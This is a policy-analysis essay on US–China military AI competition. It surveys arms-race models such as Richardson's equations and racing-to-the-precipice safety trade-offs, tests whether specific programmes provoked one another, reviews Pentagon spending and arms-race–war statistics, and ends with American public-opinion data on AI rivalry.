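Repeated play can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. If states expect to meet repeatedly, with no known last round, each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats. The threat works only if they care enough about the future and can detect cheating. AGI complicates this reasoning because its arrival might end the game. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and the cautious path brings large benefits in the meantime.

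How quickly a state can detect cheating may decide whether an agreement lasts. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets the value of keeping an agreement at 1 and compares it with the expected value of breaking it and racing. Suppose that winning the race is worth 2, that losing or catastrophe is worth nothing, and that the race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the other side notices at once, the state that cheats might win half of the races that avoid catastrophe. Cheating is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8, so the state would keep the agreement. If it can build a lead in secret and win 80% of those races, cheating is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28, and it would break the agreement.

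### Richardson's equations

A build-up usually takes years, and each side can adjust as it goes. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who pioneered weather forecasting by calculation, described such a build-up with two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

- *x* and *y* are the two states' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change over time, *t*.
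- *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms.
- *a* and *b* measure how strongly the cost and burden of a state's own arms hold it back.
- *g* and *h* cover whatever would make each state arm even if its rival had nothing. Richardson had grievances in mind, but for military AI they could also include commercial progress and lobbying.

The two levels stabilize if *ab* > *kl*, meaning that the burden of arms outweighs the reactions. If *kl* is greater and both states have some independent reason to arm, the levels rise without limit in the model, though real states would run out of money or change their policies first.

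If *k* and *l* are 0.5 and the other four constants are 1, each state's arsenal holds steady at 2 units. At that level, reaction and independent motives push it up by 0.5 × 2 + 1, or 2, and the burden pushes it down by 2. Without any reaction, each arsenal would have settled at 1 unit, so in this example half of it comes from parallel modernisation and half from the race.

If a state overestimates its rival's arms by 50 percent, it reacts to 1.5 units for every real one, which has the same effect as raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.75.

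| Illustrative case | First state settles at | Second state settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reacts to the other | 1 | 1 |
| Both react to accurate estimates | 2 | 2 |
| Only the first overestimates, by half | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Each overestimates the other by half | 4 | 4 |

If each state overestimates the other's strength by half, both end up with twice the arms they would have had with accurate estimates. Even when only one state makes this error, the other also buys more than it otherwise would have. If each state thought the other twice as strong as it was, *k* and *l* would in effect be 1, and the build-up would never level off.

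Underestimation has a smaller effect than overestimation. If each state underestimated the other by half, both would settle at about 1.3, which is 0.7 below the level they would reach with accurate estimates, whereas overestimating by half puts them 2 above it. Pairs of states that err equally often in both directions would therefore be more heavily armed, on average, than pairs that judge correctly. Secrecy and budget interests are among the causes of misjudgement and can make such errors last.

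Richardson's equations leave out leaders' ability to plan ahead, bargain or learn that an estimate was wrong. They also require a common unit of arms, and it is hard to think of one that covers targeting software, cyber tools and office assistants. The equations are more useful for showing how errors can grow than for forecasting how much military AI anyone will buy.

They do not predict war either. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that Richardson and other early researchers found that rapid arming and war tended to go together. A later researcher found no added risk of war from brief bursts of arming, and another found that the link did not hold for nuclear build-ups or for races between bitter rivals.

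### The rivalry coefficient

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, use a "rivalry coefficient", written ψ, to describe how much a rival's strength hurts a state:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

The AI arms race can be modelled as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country neglects safety to gain speed. In this model, the danger of being dominated by a rival seems immediate to each country, while the danger from badly aligned AI lies in the future, so each reduces its safety effort towards the minimum it can get away with.

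Suppose a state's security equals its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. An extra unit of the state's own capability adds 1 to its security whatever the value of ψ, so in this formula greater rivalry gives it no more reason to race. Rivalry does affect whether a joint slowdown would help. If both states cut their capability from 10 to 8, each state's security falls from 5 to 4 when ψ is 0.5, but rises from −5 to −4 when ψ is 1.5. Both gain only if ψ is greater than 1, meaning that the rival's capability hurts each state more than an equal amount of its own helps. Otherwise, the case for slowing down has to come from a danger that the formula leaves out, such as an accident that harms both.

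A rival's strength can therefore harm a state without making it buy more. ψ measures only that harm, whereas Richardson's *k* measures how much more the state buys in response. Evidence that American officials fear Chinese AI would suggest a high ψ, but it would not show how much less the Pentagon would buy if China stopped developing it.

### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked how much safety competitors give up to win. In their model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

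A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| *µ* | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability, including their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
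|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the top row, learning about the rival raises the danger from 33% to 42% because some races are close. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader has to take enough risk to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. With a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.5 and accepts a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows it to take every precaution. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, and they are fairly unlikely to all be weak at once.

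In the bottom row, by contrast, where skill counts for little and enmity is moderate, learning about the rival makes disaster less likely. But total ignorance is always at least as safe as either alternative. Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. With *µ* at 2, enmity at 1 and no information, the chance of disaster is zero for two teams and 60% for five.

The advice to stay ignorant depends partly on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part too. In their model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. Public knowledge in this model is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

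Better information might have slowed the race to build the first atomic bomb. American scientists feared that Germany was close to a bomb, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to promote the American one if he had known the Germans would fail.

Armstrong and colleagues also let each team choose its safety level only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. If a firm can hide its latest progress, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so restraint is harder to sustain. Their model is probably the better guide to an agreement that has to last for years. States may be calmer if they do not know how close the race is, but they still need to be able to detect when another state breaks the agreement.

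### When shared danger makes a pause worthwhile

Armstrong and colleagues treated a rival's victory as no worse than a disaster. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow disaster to be much worse than defeat. They ask when even a purely self-interested state would gain from a moratorium on superintelligence.

Two states each race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a pausing state that wins has none. Four other quantities affect the choice:

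- *C* is how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. At 1, losing is worth nothing. At 0, it is as good as winning.
- The capability gap is how far one state leads the other.
- *σ* is technological uncertainty. When it is low, the stronger state almost always wins.

If *s* is a state's own safety level (0.85 for racing and 1 for pausing) and *r* is its rival's, the state's expected payoff is:

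P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

The first part covers what happens if the state wins, safely or not. The second covers a rival's victory, which can also end in catastrophe for both. The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally capable states.

| *W* | *σ* | A mutual pause is stable once *C* exceeds | Pausing pays whatever the rival does once *C* exceeds |
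|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the top row, both states race if *C* is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of "Trust". If *C* is 3, for example, a state should pause if it thinks its rival's chance of pausing is above about 48%. Above 8.9, each state pauses out of self-interest even if it expects the other to race, because the danger depends on the winner's precautions and a careful state that might still win makes everyone safer. This cannot happen in the model of Abraham and colleagues, where a single racer creates the full danger.

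A gap between the states can prevent them from both pausing. Suppose that *W* is 1, *σ* is 0.1 and one state leads by 0.2 on the model's scale. The leader should pause whatever its rival does once *C* exceeds about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* has a more hopeful result, in which a laggard that is moderately hostile or not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

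The case for a moratorium depends heavily on the model's assumption that a pausing state can still build superintelligence, only more slowly and in complete safety. If both states pause, one of them wins and nobody suffers a catastrophe. A real moratorium might leave everyone without the technology for decades, or fail to make it safe in the end. Some governments would be much less willing to pause if they expected either outcome.

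The 15% risk is also a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. The model uses the same number to set how much speed a racer gains, so changing it affects both the danger of racing and the benefit. The model therefore leaves out the government most likely to race, which is one that believes it can go much faster at very little risk.

Roussel and colleagues think that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts and governments see a growing danger from uncontrolled AI. They cite the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks, and the AI safety institutes that followed. But Hegseth's January 2026 instruction to treat delay as the greater risk is evidence against this, at least for military AI. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with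 the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

However, shared danger can encourage restraint in other models too. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can race or keep to the pace at which safety research advances, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If racing would raise profits by 10% a year and the safe pace by 5%, the safe pace is worth at least as much as racing once racing carries the equivalent of a 5% yearly risk of disaster.

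When two firms compete, racing is the only stable outcome if the risk is low. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can be stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Racing is no longer stable when the risk is high. Even very rapid progress in safety research does not rule out a race, since each firm may still expect the other to hurry.

### States as single players

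All the models of countries treat each country as a single player with fixed aims. Roussel and colleagues admit that real policy results from many smaller contests inside a country. American elections, for instance, may lead a governing party to prefer short-term gains to the country's long-term interest.

In a stag hunt, a country that is sure of its rival's restraint gets 4 by holding back and 3 by arming. But if the governing party expects arming to bring it political benefits worth 2, its payoff from arming rises to 5, and it will behave as though the country were in a prisoner's dilemma. Foreign reassurance would then achieve little, because the party's reason for arming is domestic.

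Officials in the same government may also have different estimates of the rival. The American armed services disagreed about Soviet missiles in the 1950s, so there was no single American value of *p*. Policy depended partly on which service the president and Congress believed.

Companies also make these models harder to apply. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer their firms and can speed up development by taking resources away from safety. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that the government's control is far from complete. American companies also release new AI models on their own schedules, which Hegseth then told the armed forces to match. Fudenberg and Koh treat firms as the players and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But the firms in their model care only about profits, while a government may accept a large loss of income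 to avoid military defeat.

The models may also be wrong about who is competing and for what. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet committed to racing to superintelligence. If they are right, a model that assumes two committed racers could encourage the United States to start the race it describes. Most military AI also has no finishing line. An army that fields a good drone this year will need a better one next year, and its rival may copy the first one cheaply. Abraham and colleagues note that a second-mover advantage would change the game they model. Chinese researchers who distil American AI models already get some of that advantage.

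Treating a state as one player is still reasonable for some decisions. For example, a US president can order the armed forces to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and a foreign government can reasonably treat that order as US policy. The assumption is much less reliable for the general pace of AI development, which depends on many companies, agencies and legislators with different goals.

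## Whether military AI programmes have provoked one another

Richardson's equations separate a state's reaction to its rival from its own reasons to arm, but they do not show how large each part is for any real country. Estimating that requires evidence about particular programmes and what prompted them.

### Three tests of reciprocal escalation

A programme counts as a response to a rival's move if it passes three tests:

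1. **Timing.** The state decided on the programme after the rival's move, and after it could have learned of that move.
2. **Content.** The programme copies what the rival did or counters it.
3. **Counterfactual.** The state would have acted differently without the rival's move.

Timing is the easiest test to check but proves the least, because even when two governments draw the same lesson from a war elsewhere, one will announce its programme first. Content takes more judgement, since the best response to a fleet may be missiles rather than another fleet. The third test matters most, but outsiders can seldom settle it because they rarely see the internal papers. Even if one programme did provoke another, the escalation is reciprocal only if the first government responds in turn.

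Scholars sometimes treat any simultaneous build-up by long-standing rivals as an arms race. Nioutsikos calls this "a brush too broad" because it leaves out how the rivalry turns two build-ups into a race.

The table applies the tests to four sequences that could be cases of provocation.

| Possible provocation and response | Timing | Content | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Third Offset strategy (2014); China's AI plan (2017) | Passes | Weak match, since the plan is mostly civilian | Doubtful |
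| Chinese military build-up; US Replicator programme (2023) | Passes | Passes, as a counter | Likely for the Pacific focus, doubtful for cheap drones in general |
| US chip controls (2022); China's drive for self-sufficiency | The drive came first, but grew afterwards | Passes | Likely for the pace |
| Beijing parade (September 2025); Anduril's drone production (March 2026) | The programme came first, but production started early | Passes | Perhaps three months |

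### The Third Offset and China's plan of 2017

In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, the US defense secretary, announced a search for technologies that would restore a military advantage he thought China and Russia were eroding. Officials called the effort the Third Offset. In the first two, during the Cold War, the United States had used nuclear weapons and then precision weapons to make up for the Soviet Union's larger forces. Robert Work, the deputy secretary, put AI and autonomous systems at the centre of the new strategy. The American strategy was therefore, at least officially, itself a response to China and Russia.

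China's AI plan of July 2017 cited the AI strategies of developed countries, and Elsa Kania showed in a report that year that PLA strategists had followed the US Third Offset strategy closely. But the plan is mostly civilian, and the AI research strategy that the Obama White House published in October 2016 is a closer model than the Third Offset for most of its contents.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's British laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Three days after the match ended, China's official military website carried an article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College on how AI would change the rules of war. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) cites the article as an example of Chinese writing about a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions.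 AlphaGo's victory might have persuaded Chinese officials to invest in AI even if the Pentagon had never announced a strategy.

Some programmes that look like part of this exchange began too early to belong to it. Project Maven began in April 2017, three months before the Chinese plan. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who helped create it, said the armed forces were collecting more drone footage, satellite images and intercepted signals than anyone could make sense of. "We had a problem we could not solve without AI," he said, according to *Mutually automated destruction* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. In 2014, the year of Hagel's announcement, Russian planners set their own goal of making 30% of Russia's combat power autonomous by 2025.

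The link from China's plan back to Washington is better documented. Schmidt and Work cited Chinese plans in 2021 when they called for faster American action. But Robert Work had already championed military AI three years before the Chinese plan appeared. The plan gave him a better argument for a policy he already favoured, and perhaps a larger audience.

### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to produce thousands of "attritable" drones, cheap enough to lose, within two years. She publicly gave China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people as the reason. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) also says the drones are intended particularly for the Pacific. The Chinese build-up came first, and the programme was a plausible counter to it.

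The war in Ukraine is the main alternative explanation. By August 2023, eighteen months of fighting had shown what cheap drones could do against a larger army. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars are likely to speed up military AI competition because they serve as testing grounds, showing which systems work and spreading that knowledge. They say they are judging the direction of this effect, not its size. If they are right, the United States and China can both speed up after watching the same war, without either reacting to the other. Even without China in mind, the Pentagon would probably have bought cheap drones, but it would have had much less reason to want them for the Pacific, where distances are far greater than at the Ukrainian front.

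Replicator also shows that a military can announce a capability well before it has one. The programme struggled to meet its targets for delivering drones to the forces, and Pentagon leaders moved it to Special Operations Command in late 2025, according to DroneXL (2026). A foreign analyst who assumed that the thousands of promised drones were in service would have overestimated American strength.

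Replicator's successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Steven Whitney explained the need at the budget briefing by pointing to Ukraine, where drones fight other drones cheaply and in large numbers. He said such weapons now change within weeks. China was the stated reason for Replicator, but Whitney's explanation for the requested increase would apply to any army that expects to face drones.

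A Chinese response to Replicator is even harder to find. The PLA's request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft dates from 2023 or 2024, so it may have come after Hicks's announcement. But Chinese interest in swarms predates Replicator by at least seven years. In 2016, a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison at an air show in Zhuhai and showed an animated film of drones destroying a missile launcher.

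### Chip controls and Chinese self-sufficiency

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, citing Chinese military use as a main reason. It tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. The controls added nothing to American forces, but they could still make China feel less safe, since a rival that supplies a country's chips can cut them off whenever it chooses.

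China had begun to pursue self-sufficiency in chips long before the controls of 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014, and the industrial plan *Made in China 2025*, published in 2015, called for much more domestic production. American action against two Chinese telecommunications companies, ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, then showed Beijing how vulnerable it was.

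American export controls probably accelerated China's effort to make its own chips. In May 2024 China opened a third phase of its chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two phases together. The controls' effect on demand may matter more than this money. While Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips, few had any reason to accept worse ones from Huawei. Cutting off the better chips gave Chinese manufacturers customers that years of subsidies had failed to win.

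The effect of the controls is hard to isolate because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after they began. Demand for AI chips then rose all over the world, so China would have had a strong reason to expand production even without the controls. In 2025, Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip weakened to comply with the rules, but Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. This is only partial evidence, because Beijing might have wanted a domestic industry whatever Washington did, or it might have reasoned, as Jervis would have predicted, that an American government that had relaxed the rules could tighten them again.

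China's retaliation over minerals meets the tests more clearly. On 2 December 2024 the United States announced another round of chip controls. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, night-vision equipment and ammunition. The timing and the choice of target leave little doubt that the controls prompted the ban. China suspended it in November 2025 during a trade truce. The Pentagon has since requested $48.7 billion for critical minerals, partly to reduce its reliance on foreign markets, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). It requested less, $46 billion, for AI infrastructure. The ban cannot explain the whole minerals request, because American officials had worried about Chinese minerals since at least 2010, when China disrupted rare earth exports to Japan.

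This is the best documented of the four sequences, but the moves in it are trade restrictions. Their effect on military AI is indirect and may both help and hurt the United States. A PLA unit that has to use a Huawei chip instead of a better Nvidia one is weaker for now. If Chinese manufacturers catch up, the United States will have lost its means of slowing the PLA down.

### The Beijing parade and Anduril's drones

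The fourth sequence comes closest to the popular picture of an arms race. *US, China race to build AI weapons*, by Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, reports that after the Beijing parade of September 2025 the Pentagon concluded that its programme for drones that fly beside fighter jets was behind China's, and that officials pressed American companies to speed up. In March 2026 Anduril, a Californian defence company, began building a similar drone, the Fury, at a new factory near Columbus, Ohio, three months ahead of schedule.

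The parade and the factory are public facts, but the link between them comes from unnamed officials. Three defence and intelligence officials described the Pentagon's conclusion, and a single defence official said that the early start was part of an effort to close the gap with China. These officials were in a position to know and may well be right, but they work for institutions that gain when Congress worries about Chinese drones.

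The American programme was much older than the parade. In April 2024 the Air Force chose the Fury as one of two designs for drones to accompany its fighters, and in January 2025 Anduril announced the Ohio factory. Before the parade, the Pentagon had also given autonomous systems their own budget line of $13.4 billion, as DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* reported. Without the parade, Anduril would very probably have built the same drone in the same factory, at most three months later.

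Anduril had its own reason to hurry, because the Air Force was preparing to choose which of the competing designs to buy in quantity. A company with a working production line has an advantage in such a contest.

It is also unclear who was copying whom. The United States flew the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a drone meant to accompany piloted fighters, in 2019, and a Chinese manufacturer showed a very similar-looking one in 2021. China may have developed the aircraft at the parade in response to American ones, in which case the two sides would have been responding to each other for years. That would be reciprocal escalation, but so far most of the evidence for it is the resemblance between the aircraft.

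### Scharre's argument against the term "arms race"

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, argued in 2021 that military competition in AI was real and risky but not an arms race.

Scharre's main reason was the small size of military AI spending. He used a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, who put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes as much as 25%. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon had spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Doubling AI spending would therefore raise the whole budget by less than 1%. He repeated the argument in October 2025, when he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI's share was about 1% and that this was "not even a priority".

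His other reason was that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon. Countries adopt it across their economies, and most private investment in it has nothing to do with arms. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, made the same point when he told The New York Times that nobody talks about an electricity arms race.

The figures for fiscal 2027 are much larger. They are requests to Congress, within a total of about $1.45 trillion.

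| What the figure covers | Amount | Share of the military budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and development, fiscal 2020 | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| AI computing under the "AI Arsenal" initiative, fiscal 2027 | $29.5 billion | 2.0% |
| AI infrastructure, "AI-enabled deterrence" and pace-setting projects, fiscal 2027 | $48.9 billion | 3.4% |
| All of the above plus the $53.6 billion drone programme, fiscal 2027 | $102.5 billion | 7.1% |

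The $29.5 billion comes from DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. Adding it to the third row could count some money twice, because that row includes a $46 billion line for government-owned AI infrastructure that appears to overlap with it. The last row is too broad a measure of AI spending, because many drones have a human pilot and much of the drone money would buy logistics and defences against drones. Only $4.5 billion of it is labelled "collaborative autonomy". The increase since 2020 is hard to measure because the older figure covers research and the newer one covers mostly buildings and chips.

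Scharre's argument still holds for AI's share alone, since two or three per cent is a small part of a budget. But Wallace's test concerns the growth of the whole budget, and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) now describes an increase of about 42% in a single year, far more than Wallace thought normal.

That increase does not amount to an AI arms race. A 42% rise implies about $430 billion of new money, of which the AI computing request is at most 7%. Most of the rest would go to things other than AI, including munitions, ships, barracks and factories. Wallace also required rapid growth in both countries, but China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% a year from 2023 to 2025. Outside analysts think the official figure omits a good deal of spending, but that spending would have to be growing very quickly to bring the total above his threshold.

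Congress may not provide the money either. The Pentagon put $350 billion of its request, including nearly all the AI and drone money, into a separate bill under reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Defense Daily's *McConnell* article reports that two senior Republican senators oppose such a bill. By mid-October 2026 Congress had passed neither that bill nor the regular budget, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026). Without reconciliation, the request would be only about 8% larger than the previous year's budget, or close to Wallace's normal range after inflation. The House's outline for a bill includes $60 billion, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*, which would bring the rise to roughly 14%.

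The Pentagon has requested $54.6 billion for Replicator's successor. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that the House committee's bill provides $1 billion, and MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Senate committee's bill adds $3 billion. If Chinese planners reacted to the request, they would be reacting to a programme that may never come close to that size.

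Scharre's remark about priorities now holds up less well than his point about AI's share. The Pentagon requested about $74 billion for drones and defences against them, slightly more than the $71.4 billion it requested for nuclear forces. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that if the reconciliation bill failed, the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap autonomous ones. This shows that autonomous weapons are a priority, although cuts to other programmes are harder to make than to promise.

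The spending test also misses some kinds of provocation. Scharre himself gives the example of poison gas, which was never a large part of the French or German military budget. Before and during the First World War, German interest in chemical weapons came partly from fear of what France was developing. Both sides suffered from gas and gained little. Spending is an especially poor guide to AI, because companies pay for most of the development and an armed force can rent a model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to build.

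The argument that compares AI to electricity has a similar weakness. A steam turbine is not a weapon, but Britain and Germany put turbines into battleships and raced to build the ships. The idea of an arms race in AI as a whole may be confused, but countries could still race to build drones that accompany fighter aircraft or tools for breaking into networks.

Scharre accepted much of this. He thought "security dilemma" was the better description, and he worried about two results of it. One is a competition in speed. Robert Work had asked what the United States would do if rivals handed decisions to machines that were faster than people, even if the decisions were bad. The other is that armed forces cut testing short to deploy first, and talk of a race encourages this. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran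 only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. Since this happened without pressure from a foreign rival, ending the competition with China would not remove the danger.

### Whether arms races lead to war

Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, came to believe that the arms race had made the First World War inevitable, and the peacemakers of 1919 agreed with him. The 1930s seemed to suggest the opposite. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* describes the view that war came because France, Britain and the United States failed to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan. Two cases are too few to settle the question, so political scientists turned to statistics.

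In a 1979 study, Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71. Critics objected to his index of arms races and to his counting each world war as many separate cases, one for each pair of countries. When Paul Diehl repeated the exercise in 1983 with different methods, 3 of 13 disputes with an arms race led to war (23%), compared with 9 of 73 without one (12%). With so few cases, this difference could easily be due to chance.

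Susan Sample tried to settle the argument in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) by combining the competing measures of arms races with the competing lists of disputes. Every combination showed a positive and statistically significant link between arms races and war, and removing the disputed cases from the world wars made little difference.

All these studies still began with disputes that had already broken out, so they missed any arms build-up that deterred a rival from entering a dispute. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, therefore first identified arms races among long-standing rivals, whether or not a dispute followed. In their data, which cover 1816 to 1993, arms races made both disputes and wars more likely.

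The evidence now favours Grey's view, though less strongly than Wallace's figures suggested. It still cannot show that arms races cause wars, because governments also arm when they expect a war. The results also transfer poorly to AI, because the researchers measured fast growth in whole military budgets or forces. Their data would not have captured a competition over 2 or 3% of a budget. If military AI makes war more likely, it will probably be through something these studies did not measure, such as less time to check a warning.

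### The view that rivals would build regardless

Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, told Congress in 1979 that Soviet spending did not respond to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Many people now say much the same about China and AI. If they are right, a country that holds back gives up an advantage and gets nothing in return. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, takes a milder position in *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach*. He calls competition with China a "chronic condition" that no grand bargain can cure, but he wants guardrails to keep it from becoming a conflict.

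A good deal of evidence supports the stronger view. China's interest in swarms, its chip fund and its anxiety about high-end chips all came before the American moves that supposedly provoked them. Commercial progress gives every armed force better AI each year, whatever its rivals do. Countries that are not competing with each other have drawn the same lessons from the war in Ukraine. Turkey and Pakistan are also developing military AI, and neither is doing so because of Replicator.

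President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972. Despite American restraint, the Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspectors who could have discovered the cheating, and military AI would be at least as easy to hide.

But some cases point the other way. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service, without waiting for a treaty. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts. His announcement passes the tests of timing and content as well as any build-up does. The third test is harder to apply, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and Gorbachev had his own reasons to bring such weapons under control.

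The view also treats building as a yes-or-no choice. China will certainly develop military AI, but what the United States does may still affect which systems China develops, how fast, and how much it tests them. According to the official, the Beijing parade brought an American production line forward by three months. That effect is small, but alarm about targeting software or cyber tools could have a larger one. The call in *PLA Daily* for faster adoption after the Iran campaign suggests that the PLA pays more attention to how the United States uses AI in war than to what it announces.

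Nobody has tested the view on military AI, because no major power has publicly given up an important system to see what its rival would do. If Congress refuses the drone money, American spending will fall far short of the plan. But Beijing would have little reason to see a dispute over budget procedure as restraint, particularly when the defense secretary is promising to get the money anyway. A fairer test would be for the United States to deliberately limit one system that China fears and can observe, and to keep the limit in place long enough for Chinese planners to change a budget.

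## How fear of AI threats changes support for nonproliferation and arms limits

A government that limited one of its own weapons would have to defend the decision at home, and the public's reaction would depend partly on what people fear. Some worry that a rival state will get ahead in military AI. Others worry that AI will reach terrorists or more governments, or that it will fail or escape human control. A politician who warns of "AI threats" could stir up any of these fears, and they do not all lead to the same policy.

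### Three fears and three policies

A frightened public might favour nonproliferation, arms limits or building more. The table shows how someone with each fear could reasonably view each policy.

| Fear | Denying AI to others | Limiting one's own forces | Building more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival state's AI | Attractive, because it slows the rival | Attractive only if the rival is likely to comply | Attractive |
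| AI reaching terrorists or more states | Attractive, and the rival may agree | Little help against terrorists, who sign no treaties | Useful for defences, but leaves more for thieves to steal |
| AI itself | Some help, since fewer users should mean fewer accidents | Attractive | Unattractive, unless a rival would build the same thing less carefully |

People may not reason this way, and researchers have tested only parts of the table. Some have run experiments that randomly assign people to read different messages, so a difference in their later answers comes from either the message or chance. Others have run surveys that measure several opinions at once, which can show that two opinions are correlated but not that one caused the other.

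### Worry about China and the wish to lead

More Americans think China leads in AI than think the United States does. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. In it, 36% said China's AI development was more advanced, 12% said the United States' was, 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. American models are several months ahead on most public tests, so many people are more pessimistic than the evidence warrants. In the same survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 22% said it mattered little or not at all.

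The groups most likely to think China is ahead care less about leading than other groups do, which suggests that fear of falling behind does not produce the wish to lead.

| Group | China is more advanced | US leadership is extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 43% | 34% |
| Republicans | 30% | 54% |
| Women | 41% | 36% |
| Men | 31% | 50% |

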